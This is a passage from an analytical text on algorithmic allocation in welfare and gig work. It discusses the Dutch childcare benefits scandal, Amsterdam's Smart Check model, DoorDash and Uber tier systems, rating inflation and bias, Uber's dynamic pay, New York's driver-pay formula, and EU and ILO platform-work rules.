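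Robodebt used simple arithmetic, but other agencies have used statistical models to choose whom to investigate. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) discuss this change in a follow-up to their account of system designers. The Dutch tax authority began using such a model for childcare benefits in 2013. The model was trained on earlier cases and gave each application a risk score, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. One factor it used was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* criticized the authority for not telling these officials why an application had scored highly.

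Officials made many of the most harmful decisions themselves. In 2014 an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. The authority also read the law so strictly that parents who could not prove a small part of their childcare costs had to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they refused them a normal repayment plan.

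Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the strict reading until October 2019. The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept challenging the authority, and the national ombudsman criticized its treatment of the Eindhoven families in 2017. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered internal documents, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for answers. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in the risk model had been unlawful and discriminatory.

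A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. It blamed ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament for passing such a harsh law and the courts for upholding it. The government resigned the following month and offered affected parents at least €30,000 each.

The scandal is therefore weak evidence that replacing officials with software causes injustice. The model was used to help select who came under suspicion, but people chose the penalties, and a court approved them. The scandal does show that a human check offers little protection when the official has only a score and a strict rule to apply.

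### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. Caseworkers already made these selections, and the city hoped the model would wrongly flag fewer people and treat groups more equally. Its designers used 15 facts about each applicant, such as earlier applications and assets, and deliberately left out nationality, gender and age. They hired outside experts and tested the model for bias.

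The Participation Council, an advisory group that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, still objected. Its members feared discrimination and resented a system that treated people who asked for help as potential cheats. A more accurate model would not have answered the second objection, which was to the system's purpose. The city listened to the council but went ahead with a trial.

Journalists from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* followed the project and described the results in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The designers reweighted the past cases in the training data, which greatly reduced the gap. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers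 did, without being better at finding the right ones. The city ended the project that November.

This was one model in one city, so its failure does not prove that a fair one is impossible. Stopping it returned the selection to caseworkers, whose decisions may have their own biases. But the city had tested the model against a stated goal before using it widely and then accepted the result, whereas Australia expanded Robodebt in 2016 without properly evaluating its own trials.

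### Who may open the files

In the United States, officials, unions and states have been fighting since 2025 over who may see and combine government records. In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit whose staff sought access to databases at the Treasury, the Social Security Administration and other agencies.

Two unions and a retirees' group sued over DOGE's access to Social Security records, which can include earnings, bank details and medical information. A federal judge in Maryland restricted that access in March 2025, but the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in June while the case continued. In August the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE staff had copied records on more than 300 million people to a cloud system without proper oversight. The agency replied that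 the data were secure.

In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected what it had told the court, acknowledging that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved. One of them had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to analyse state voter rolls. By then, the government's personnel chief had said that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, but the disputes over the data continued.

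States have also resisted handing over records. In 2025 the Department of Agriculture demanded personal details of people who had applied for food aid, and 21 states and the District of Columbia sued. In October a federal judge in California blocked the demand as it applied to those states. Another judge there ruled in December that immigration officers could use basic information, such as addresses, from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

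These disputes are about ownership and input data, two parts of an allocator, but they do not show that conflict moved there from caseworkers' offices. The agencies had kept computer records for decades, and many of the lawsuits are mainly about privacy or immigration enforcement. The disputes matter for allocation because whoever can combine the records can check every claimant at once, as Australia did, and could use information given for one purpose to decide something else.

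### Whether caseworkers are any fairer

Defenders of automation can point to the Dutch official who judged a student by his car. Software applies the same rule to everyone, and in Bihar automated payments gave officials fewer chances to take a cut. Bovens and Zouridis cite research finding that decisions followed the law much more closely when an expert system (a program that applies legal rules) fully supported officials. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of a decision and officials relied on it too much. On that evidence, adding a person to an automated process may be worse than automating it completely.

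Caseworkers also made mistakes under Robodebt. An officer reviewed the bank statements and employment contract that Ms H sent in and wrongly decided that she had worked for the whole year. Under the old manual system, about 20% of people who received a letter turned out to have no debt, roughly the same share as under Robodebt. But this comparison leaves out people who never saw the letter and so never corrected the figures.

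Another argument for automation is that it leaves records. A claimant may struggle to prove that an official disliked them, whereas a court can examine a formula that treats thousands of people the same way. Amato's case supports this, since hundreds of thousands of other debts had the same flaw as hers. But the debt notices did not explain the calculation, and the most damaging records were legal advice and internal documents that the software did not produce. These became public mainly because a new government set up a royal commission.

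Before Robodebt, a claimant could explain an income mismatch to an officer, who was supposed to ask the employer before calculating a debt. Afterwards, a claimant had to notice the letter, understand income averaging and find old payslips. Individuals lost much of their ability to object, while legal aid lawyers and class-action firms gained a single method to challenge, and a successful challenge could affect everyone. People who have to pay while they wait for a test case are worse off under this arrangement. In the Amato test case, the debt dated from March 2018, and the government conceded 20 months later.

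These claimants were all trying to keep their welfare payments, not competing with one another for rank, so their cases are better evidence about power than about status competition. The cases support Bovens and Zouridis's claim that designers gained power over individual decisions, although ministers, senior officials and courts decided how long the designers could keep that power.

In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis suggested that agencies let more people object by publishing their decision trees online, consulting panels of claimants, and promising that staff would look at individual cases on request. Amsterdam's welfare recipients had something close to such a panel and could criticize Smart Check before it assessed any real applications. Robodebt's designers consulted no outside welfare groups about how the scheme might affect people.

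## Ratings, tiers and competition among gig workers

Gig workers, who find jobs one at a time through an app, compete with one another all day, whereas welfare claimants rarely do. Only one courier can deliver a given meal, and software decides who gets the offer, often based partly on each worker's record. Couriers therefore still have a reason to get ahead of one another, even with no dispatcher to please.

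### How DoorDash ranks its couriers

DoorDash, an American food delivery company, gives its couriers Platinum, Gold or Silver status, or none. DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating* sets out the rules for most of the United States. Couriers earn points for the share of offers they accept, the share of accepted orders they complete, their customer rating, punctuality and delivery quality, and the number of orders they have delivered in the past 30 days. The total determines their status once they have made 50 deliveries.

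DoorDash gives Platinum couriers priority for all offers, followed by Gold, then Silver, then everyone else. Higher status also improves a courier's chance of seeing the best-paid orders. DoorDash also sets a separate minimum customer rating and warns in a disclosure filed in Colorado that couriers who fall below it may lose access to some work or to their account.

The published rules don't limit the number of Platinum couriers, but priority is a positional good. If ten couriers are waiting for five orders and only two have Platinum status, those two will probably get an order each. If all ten have it, each has an even chance, as they would without tiers.

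The way a company combines workers' performance figures affects which jobs they can turn down without losing their tier. An earlier DoorDash pilot, described in *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible*, gave up to 35 points for completing orders, 30 for punctuality, 25 for accepting offers and 10 for customer ratings. Platinum, the top tier, required 75 points, so a courier with full marks on everything else could reach it with no points for acceptance. DoorDash's *New York City Dasher Rewards Program* instead sets a separate minimum for each figure.

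| Status in New York City | Offers accepted | Orders completed | On time | Deliveries in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 65% | 95% | 75% | No minimum |
| Gold | 85% | 95% | 80% | No minimum |
| Platinum | 85% | 97% | 85% | 200 |

A New York courier who accepts 84% of offers stays at Silver, however punctual they are.

Suppose a courier under an 85% rule receives 100 offers, and 25 of them cost $2 more in time and fuel than they pay. The courier can decline only 15, so has to accept ten bad orders and lose $20. This is worthwhile if the higher status brings in more than $20 of extra work. But if every courier does the same, nobody gains an advantage and they all lose $20, like Frank's job candidates with their new suits. Unlike the suits, the extra deliveries benefit customers, who get their dinner, and DoorDash, which gets its unpopular orders delivered.

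Uber has a similar scheme for drivers, called Uber Pro. Under Uber's (2026) terms, drivers earn at least one point per trip, and the points reset to zero every three months. To reach the higher tiers, drivers may also have to meet targets for acceptance, cancellations, star ratings and safe driving. Drivers in Diamond, the top tier, go to the front of the queue for airport passengers. Both companies can change their rules at any time. In 2026 Uber relaxed the acceptance and cancellation requirements for the Gold tier.

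Tiers also help companies compete with each other for workers. *Visible hands* (Maffie, 2024) draws on interviews with 40 Uber drivers and a survey of 210 people who drove for Uber and its main American rival, Lyft. As drivers rose through the Uber Pro levels, they moved 3.5 to 12 percentage points of their working time from Lyft to Uber. Maffie argues that Uber protects cooperative drivers when demand is weak and leaves the others to absorb the losses. Drivers who want to stay independent of Uber therefore have to accept a lower rank.

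### Why a few hundredths of a star matter

Customer ratings are a poor basis for ranking people because most ratings are nearly perfect. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, collected examples of this "rating inflation". On the freelance marketplace oDesk, the average rose from below 4 stars to about 4.8 over nine years, and better work could not explain the whole increase. In 2015, Uber drivers with an average of 4.6 risked losing their accounts. Customers who know this have a reason to give five stars for an ordinary ride, so a lower rating looks like a complaint.

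When scores are this close together, a tiny difference can move a worker far down the ranking. Suppose 100 workers have average ratings that follow a bell curve centered on 4.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A worker rated 4.79 would rank about 58th, and one rated 4.72 about 95th. If the ratings were ten times as spread out, the same 0.07 difference would move a worker six places at most.

Much of the difference between workers' ratings may also be luck. If two equally good workers each have a 94% chance of getting five stars from a customer and a 6% chance of getting one star, their averages after 100 ratings each will differ by at least 0.08 stars about two-thirds of the time.

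Small differences in ratings can also reflect prejudice. In 2025 Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of a home-services platform in the United States and Canada. The study covered 100,759 jobs, and 85% of customers gave five stars, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*. White workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned, because the platform used ratings to calculate pay, according to the researchers' *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*. When the platform replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down, the gaps in ratings and income disappeared. The researchers studied only men, so the result may not apply to women.

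Garg and Johari looked at how to make ratings more informative instead of simpler. They analysed a randomized trial on a freelance marketplace, where 80.6% of freelancers received the top star rating. When the form offered phrases such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired", fewer than 35.8% received the top answer. Clients were up to 30.8% more likely to rehire someone after choosing the top answer on one of the verbal scales than after giving the top number.

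Of these two remedies, a thumbs-up hides most differences between workers, while a stricter scale reveals more of them. *Two is better than one* (2026) offers a possible compromise. It proves, for a model of yes-or-no ratings, that a platform can usually rank items more accurately by asking half its users one question and the other half another. A more accurate ranking gives jobs to better workers but doesn't create more jobs, and it may encourage everyone to try harder for a place near the top.

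### From the dispatcher to the customer

A taxi dispatcher can save the airport trips for friends, or for drivers who pay for them. Drivers gain nothing by flattering software that assigns trips by location and tier. This can help people who lack the right connections, and *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, argues that algorithmic allocation has "democratised access to work". It also says that platforms aren't very transparent, and that they use what they know and workers don't in ways that make workers' finances more precarious. None of the studies discussed here measured how common favouritism was before the apps, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

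Customers now do part of the dispatcher's job, and workers have good reason to please them. For *"Making Out" While Driving* (2022), Lindsey Cameron interviewed 63 ride-hailing drivers in 23 North American cities and worked as a driver between 2016 and 2019. Some drivers played what Cameron calls a "relational game", trying to win high ratings by pleasing passengers. One kept three phone chargers, two blankets, water, gum and an umbrella in the car. Others comforted upset passengers. This resembles the way workers used to flatter supervisors, but it is less wasteful because passengers got something they wanted. The drivers who played this game did not report earning more in tips.

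Customers can be as biased as dispatchers, but ratings can reduce that bias by giving customers a record to judge. On the French service BlaBlaCar, private drivers offer seats on long trips and passengers choose whom to ride with. In *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, Lambin and Palikot (2026) found that new drivers from ethnic minorities earned 11.6% less than similar drivers from the majority. The gap shrank as drivers gained reviews and was no longer statistically significant after 20 reviews.

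Lambin and Palikot used a 2018 railway strike to test whether the reviews themselves affected drivers' revenue. Drivers who happened to be driving on strike days filled about 50% more seats and collected reviews faster. Their revenue was higher after the strike, and the increase was 61% larger for minority drivers.

New BlaBlaCar drivers charged less to attract reviews. Their discounts fell from more than 8% before the first review to about 1% by the fifteenth. In Lambin and Palikot's model, minority drivers cut their prices further below the most profitable level than other newcomers did, and also put in more effort. Ratings therefore gave them a way to overcome prejudice, but at their own expense. BlaBlaCar differs from ordinary gig work because its drivers are not professionals and usually planned to make the trip anyway.

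### How workers respond to a score

Every driver Cameron interviewed could recite their rating to two decimal places, although the company required only a rating in the mid-4s. Cameron saw no concrete benefit in raising a rating from 4.8 to 4.9, yet one driver spent two months trying to do so just for fun. Where star ratings now count towards a tier, a slightly higher rating may bring in more work, so the same behaviour would be weaker evidence that drivers care about the number itself.

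Other drivers played an "efficiency game", in which they tried to earn as much as possible for their driving time. They avoided conversation, refused to stop for fast food, and kept their own records because they did not trust the app's figures. Some manipulated the app to get better rides. These drivers were competing for income and paid little attention to customer ratings.

In *Gamification and work games*, Vasudevan and Chan (2022) examined how drivers responded to an app that Uber redesigned in 2018 around individual rewards. They describe workers resisting such systems by inventing their own games. A company that publishes a ranking may therefore not know which contest its workers will take seriously.

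Hidden rules make it harder for workers to know what to compete on. Hatim Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021) draws on more than three years of interviews, records and observation at a freelance platform that had introduced a secret scoring algorithm. Freelancers' reactions depended on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had fallen. Rahman uses "invisible cage" to mean control by criteria that workers cannot predict.

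Bellesia and colleagues (2023) summarize this and similar research in *Algorithms and their Affordances*. Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores. Others tried to comply by contacting fewer clients or undervaluing their own work. Keeping the scoring rules secret may make a score harder to manipulate, but honest workers can then spend time guessing at rules the platform could have explained.

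Low scores can also shut people out without a formal ban. Alex Wood and colleagues interviewed 107 online freelancers in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa for a study published in 2019. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, summarizes their finding that ratings and rankings steered work away from lower-rated freelancers, sometimes threatening their livelihoods even though they remained on the platform. Wang adds that freelancers who get no work usually cannot tell whether the cause is a worse ranking, lower demand or clients' preferences. They may never complain, because they have no single decision to contest.

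More recent work suggests that these conditions persist. Wang cites a 2026 survey by two EU agencies of 3,830 platform workers in 15 countries. Of those surveyed, 43% faced a combination of surveillance, competitive incentives and limited freedom over their work. The agencies used a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach), so the figure may not apply to platform workers in general.

Drivers also develop theories about what the software rewards. *QuaLLM* (2024) used a language model to sort complaints in drivers' online forums. It counted 2,765 complaints about unclear ride assignments and earnings, 11% of the total. One driver thought the algorithm gave better rides to people who accepted most offers, rarely cancelled, and both received and gave high ratings. Uber Pro's published rules now confirm that acceptance, cancellations and the ratings drivers receive can matter, but they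 do not mention the ratings drivers give to passengers. A driver who rates every passenger highly to get better rides may be adding to rating inflation without any benefit.

### Comparisons with human managers

The clearest comparison with a human dispatcher comes from a Chinese warehouse. For *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues ran a 15-day experiment with Alibaba in 2019. Olin Blog (2021) reports that they randomly divided 50 workers who collected products for orders into two groups, one that received its product lists from a person and one that received them from an algorithm.

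Workers thought the algorithm was fairer than a human, and those whose lists came from it were 15.56–17.86% more efficient, according to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*. The algorithm did not need to distribute the work more fairly to have this effect. The researchers, quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, write that people worked more productively when an algorithm "seemingly" drove the process. Some workers may have suspected a human of having favourites.

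This supports the idea that impersonal assignment can reduce resentment. But the experiment was small and took place in one warehouse, where everyone received work without having to outrank anyone, so it shows little about couriers whose status determines how long they wait for an order. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber, cites earlier research in which workers found algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than those of human managers.

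Workers may also object less to a machine even when it treats them worse. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe three times. After each attempt, a manager rated each player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the rating determined their pay.

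| Manager | Average pay per attempt | Compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| Human with advice from the rule-based AI | 26 cents | No clear drop in fairness ratings or motivation |
| Rule-based AI | 18 cents | No clear drop in fairness ratings or motivation |
| AI trained on ratings of gameplay videos | 11 cents | Lower fairness ratings and motivation |

Under a human manager, players thought a rating was unfair if it was lower than their own opinion of their skill. This gap mattered much less under the rule-based AI, but it mattered again when a person delivered ratings based on the same AI's advice. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to see disrespect in a machine's decision, and warn that this could allow "silent exploitation".

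The experiment lasted about 40 minutes, and the players could not talk to one another, so they could not organize. Still, it gives reason to doubt that calm workers are proof that a system has settled a conflict fairly. Players who earned 40% less stayed just as motivated, which saved the employer money but did not make the division of pay any fairer.

### Standing among colleagues

Competing for jobs is different from competing for colleagues' respect. Cameron describes older research on factory workers who turned piece-rate quotas into a game. They taught newcomers the rules, asked each other how they were doing, and admired the winners. The sociologist Michael Burawoy saw successful players strut around the shop floor. Workers also punished people who broke the rules, so colleagues' opinion could limit competition as well as encourage it.

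Most of Cameron's drivers did not know any other drivers. Asked whether he ever saw any, one said he saw their cars on the passenger app. Drivers showed Cameron their ratings and compliments with evident pride, and one was pleased by an email that put him in the top 10%. Since most had no colleagues to impress, their pride looks more like satisfaction with their own work, or with customers' approval, than a struggle for standing among peers.

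Isolated workers may still compete with one another. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a study of food delivery platforms, cites research finding that couriers share information selectively because they compete for scarce work. For example, a courier who knows which restaurant has the most orders might tell a friend but not post it in a group of 500.

Workers do help each other in other ways. Uber drivers have used online forums to work out how the company allocates rides, according to earlier research cited in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. In Jakarta, drivers for ride-hailing apps have developed a shared understanding of the city's transport market that sometimes contradicts how the software represents it. Rida Qadri, who studied these drivers, also describes how their groups organized mutual aid during the COVID-19 pandemic. But Cameron notes that most gig workers have not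 joined online forums, so researchers who recruit people there may overestimate how common cooperation is.

Researchers have studied how ratings affect pay and access to work much more closely than how they affect status among workers. None of the studies here measured whether couriers respect a Platinum colleague more, or whether a driver would give up income to keep a Diamond badge. Platinum couriers also get better orders, so a study would need to separate the badge from its rewards. A company could give some couriers a visible tier that had no effect on their jobs and see whether they worked harder to keep it, much as Charness and colleagues did when they ranked students who all earned the same wage.

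## The contest over gig-work pay formulas and data

Drivers and couriers of every tier need to know what a job will pay. Ride-hailing companies used to calculate pay in a way drivers could check. Now an algorithm often sets the pay for each trip, and drivers, companies and regulators compete to influence the formula or the figures it uses.

### From a fixed share to a price for each trip

When Uber first came to Britain, the fare depended on a trip's distance and duration. Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%, so a driver who knew the fare could calculate the company's cut. According to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a page recruiting drivers for a lawsuit against Uber, the company began setting prices before each trip in 2020. It introduced "dynamic" pricing in London in early 2023 and had extended it nationwide by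 that summer. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, a University of Oxford study, explains that the passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary independently. Both depend on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

Suppose a driver makes two trips, for which the passengers pay £10 and £40.

| Passenger pays | Uber keeps a fixed 25% | Driver gets | Uber's share varies by trip | Driver gets |
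|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £2.50 | £7.50 | £0.50 (5%) | £9.50 |
| £40 | £10.00 | £30.00 | £18.00 (45%) | £22.00 |
| £50 in total | £12.50 | £37.50 | £18.50 (37%) | £31.50 |

The average of Uber's two cuts, 5% and 45%, is still 25%, but Uber now keeps 37% of the combined fares because it takes 45% of the larger one.

A fixed share also gave drivers and Uber a common interest in higher fares. When fares and driver pay are set separately, Uber can charge a passenger £5 more without paying the driver more. In February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' past behaviour. Such an algorithm could learn that a driver accepts low-paid trips and keep offering them, although the Oxford researchers did not test whether Uber's does.

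### What the drivers' records showed

After the change, Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports. Some drivers asked passengers what they had paid, until Uber banned this. But British law lets people demand a copy of the data an organization holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made these requests on drivers' behalf, and 258 drivers gave the researchers their records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

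Uber typically supplied 40 to 45 files per driver, with no trip number to link fares to payments. The researchers matched them by time and calculated how much of each fare the driver had received. The files did not show passengers' fares correctly for the year before dynamic pricing, so the study has no figures for Uber's share in that year.

Hourly pay depends on whether waiting counts as work. Uber pays drivers only from when they accept a trip, but an employment tribunal ruled that they are also working while they wait for one, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2021. The table shows average pay adjusted for inflation, before costs such as fuel and insurance.

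| Pay per hour | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including time spent waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding time spent waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Roughly four-fifths of the 14% fall therefore came from drivers spending more of their time waiting. Drivers blamed this on Uber's recruitment of new drivers. If they were right, much of the loss came from more people competing for trips, and returning to the old fixed share would not by itself reverse it.

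The averages also hide large differences between drivers. Of the 114 with complete records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Those who earned more tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered.

Uber's average share per trip stayed at about 25%, but its median share was 29%. On some trips it took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be larger on expensive trips. After paying the driver, Uber had £11.70 left for each hour a driver spent on trips, compared with £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022. Both figures are before Uber's other costs.

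The researchers also tested how well past trips predicted later pay. They gave a statistical model more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance and the time of day. The model predicted 2022 pay well when trained on trips from 2021, but when trained on 2022 trips, it predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2023 trips worked well for 2024. Drivers don't have 1.5 million trips to learn from, but they may eventually be able to learn the new pattern.

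The study cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers. Its volunteers were a small share of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, and people with complaints may have been more likely to join. BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Worker Info Exchange commissioned the study, while the paper describes a partnership and credits an Oxford research programme for support.

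Uber told the BBC that some of the claims were "totally false". It said that drivers saw what they would earn before accepting a trip, and that its average share over a week had been stable for several years. In a statement in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber also said that British drivers took home more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer hours. Uber also calculates its share differently, subtracting passenger discounts and costs such as London's congestion charge. The two sides partly agree, since the study also found a stable average share per trip.

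The drivers' campaign has since moved to the courts. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reported that Worker Info Exchange International had sued Uber in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries. The group claims that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. The lawsuit also alleges that the pay system breaks privacy law, according to Booth (2026), in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

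### Logging off to raise the price

Some drivers have tried to raise their pay by changing the data. Ride-hailing apps use surge pricing, charging more when there are too few drivers for the number of passengers. The app counts only drivers who are logged in, so a group can fake a shortage by logging off together. In 2017 the researchers Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson described Uber drivers organizing this, based on interviews in London and New York and posts on a drivers' forum. Uber replied that the practice was neither widespread nor allowed, and that it had technical safeguards against it.

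Two years later, the television station WJLA showed drivers doing the same at Reagan National Airport near Washington. They switched off their apps shortly before a flight landed, waited a minute or two for the surge to build, and logged back in to collect the higher pay. In a 2020 article in *Nature Communications*, Malte Schröder and colleagues examined price data from 137 places around the world and found patterns that artificial shortages could explain, although prices alone cannot prove that drivers coordinated.

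These schemes are hard to keep going because each driver gains by cheating. Suppose 30 drivers are waiting at an airport, and a $10 bonus appears only if fewer than five of them are logged in. If all 30 log off and each then gets a trip before the bonus disappears, they earn an extra $300 in total. But a driver who secretly stays logged in can get the first trip with the bonus, and if five drivers do this, nobody gets one. An airport car park suits the tactic because drivers can watch one another, whereas most of the drivers Cameron interviewed knew no other drivers.

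The drivers at the airport earned a few extra dollars at their passengers' expense, but the company still controlled the formula. Setting fares and driver pay separately also makes the tactic less reliable, because a higher fare no longer guarantees higher pay.

### New York's formula and the lockouts

In New York, Uber and Lyft also changed the number of drivers who were logged in, but they did it to pay less. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission has set a minimum payment for each trip since 2019. New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) explains the formula, which until 2025 was:

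minimum pay = (miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) ÷ utilization rate

The utilization rate is the share of logged-in time that drivers spend carrying passengers. Dividing trip pay by this rate compensates drivers for their logged-in time without a passenger. If drivers have a passenger only half the time, a trip worth $20 by distance and duration must pay $40.

The commission checked the industry-wide rate each January. If the rate had been at least 53% in the previous year, the formula used 58%. If it had been lower, then for a year starting in March the formula used the actual rate. A small fall below 53% could therefore make every trip much more expensive for the companies.

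Suppose drivers are logged in for 2 million hours a year and carry passengers for 1.04 million of them. The companies can raise the rate by locking waiting drivers out of the app for 40,000 hours. The last two rows of the table show the effect on an hour-long trip worth $20 before the adjustment.

| | Without lockouts | With lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours logged in | 2,000,000 | 1,960,000 |
| Hours with passengers | 1,040,000 | 1,040,000 |
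| Actual utilization rate | 52% | 53.1% |
| Rate used in the formula | 52% | 58% |
| Minimum pay for the trip | $38.46 | $34.48 |

Removing 2% of the logged-in hours let the companies cut the minimum by 10% while carrying the same passengers. A locked-out driver may still be waiting in the car to work, but the formula no longer counts that time. As with Colombia's poverty score, a sharp threshold made a small change in the data very valuable.

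The commission had expected the companies to keep drivers busy by hiring fewer new ones. Instead, the companies kept recruiting and restricted access to their apps in 2019 and again in 2024, sometimes locking drivers out mid-shift. Lockouts could spread because drivers shut out of one app would log in to the other, which gave the second company a reason to shut them out too.

Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025) reported that the commission passed new rules in June. The formula now uses fixed rates of 53.3% for time and 68.5% for distance, which the commission estimated from the most recent 12 months without lockouts and can change only through a public comment process. Companies must give drivers 72 hours' notice before restricting their access on a given day, and must let them stay available for 16 hours after they log in. They can still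 remove a driver without notice for misconduct or for turning down too many trips. Each violation of the rules carries a $500 fine.

Fixed rates remove most of the benefit of a lockout, but they also weaken the companies' financial reason to limit the number of drivers. At a rate of 53.3%, the hour-long trip pays at least $37.52, or $20 for each hour logged in if drivers have passengers 53.3% of the time. If new recruits push that share down to 45%, a driver on the minimum earns $16.89 per logged-in hour until the commission changes the rate.

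The two sides also disputed the cost of running a car, which determines the rate per mile. Consultants paid by Uber estimated that buying a vehicle cost its owner 13.8 cents a mile, while the city's economist, James Parrott, put it at 28 cents. Parrott relied partly on a survey of drivers, who had an interest in reporting high costs. Only 4.8% gave usable answers, although Parrott checked these against public data where possible.

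Uber and Lyft objected that Parrott had treated old cars as almost worthless. The commission accepted this and lowered its proposed rate from 87.1 to 85 cents a mile. Transport Topics reported the smaller raise under the headline *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. Minimum pay still rose about 5%, to $29.07 for a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes. Lyft warned that higher pay would raise fares, reduce demand and so leave drivers worse off overall. The commission replied that companies had often made such predictions since the first pay rules, and that it had not seen enough evidence to support them.

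### New rights in the European Union

New York regulates pay directly, while the European Union has focused on what workers can find out and challenge. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Platform Work Directive, requires member states to write minimum rights into national law. It also presumes that people are employees if the facts show that a platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise.

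Suppose an app offers a driver in Milan €22 for a trip that costs the passenger €40. Under the directive, the company must tell drivers the main factors its system uses, the weight of each, and how their own behaviour affects the result. It must do so by their first working day, before changes that affect their working conditions, and whenever they ask. But the directive does not expressly require the company to disclose the passenger's fare or the goal the system is built to maximize.

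The driver can also ask for an explanation of the €22 and talk to a contact person with authority to deal with the matter. If the driver requests a review, the company must reply in writing within two weeks and give its reasons. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the company must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible, and take steps to prevent similar decisions. The company can keep a price that is low but lawful.

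The rules on losing work are stricter. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Platforms may not use data about private conversations or try to predict who will join a union. They must also provide a private channel where workers can contact one another, which could help drivers who have no colleagues to share information with.

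All but four EU countries missed the 2 December deadline for putting these rights into law, and unions feared that some governments would weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Germany and Denmark had not published draft laws, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that the European Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act swiftly.

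Workers already had some protection under older laws. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. The ruling limited what the formula could count against a worker, rather than only requiring an explanation of it.

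### The international convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all have votes, adopted a convention on platform work on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. The vote was 406 to 8, according to MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*. The United States government voted against the convention.

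The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) will take effect a year after two countries ratify it, and will bind only ratifying countries. Its rules on automated decisions are weaker than the European Union's.

| | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The main factors and their relative weight | Whether the platform uses automated systems, and how far they affect working conditions or access to work |
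| Explanation | For any automated decision | For significant decisions that harm working arrangements or access to work |
| Review | On request, with an answer within two weeks | For unpaid money, suspension or dismissal |
| Human role | A person must decide on suspension or dismissal | "Appropriate human involvement" in explanations and reviews |

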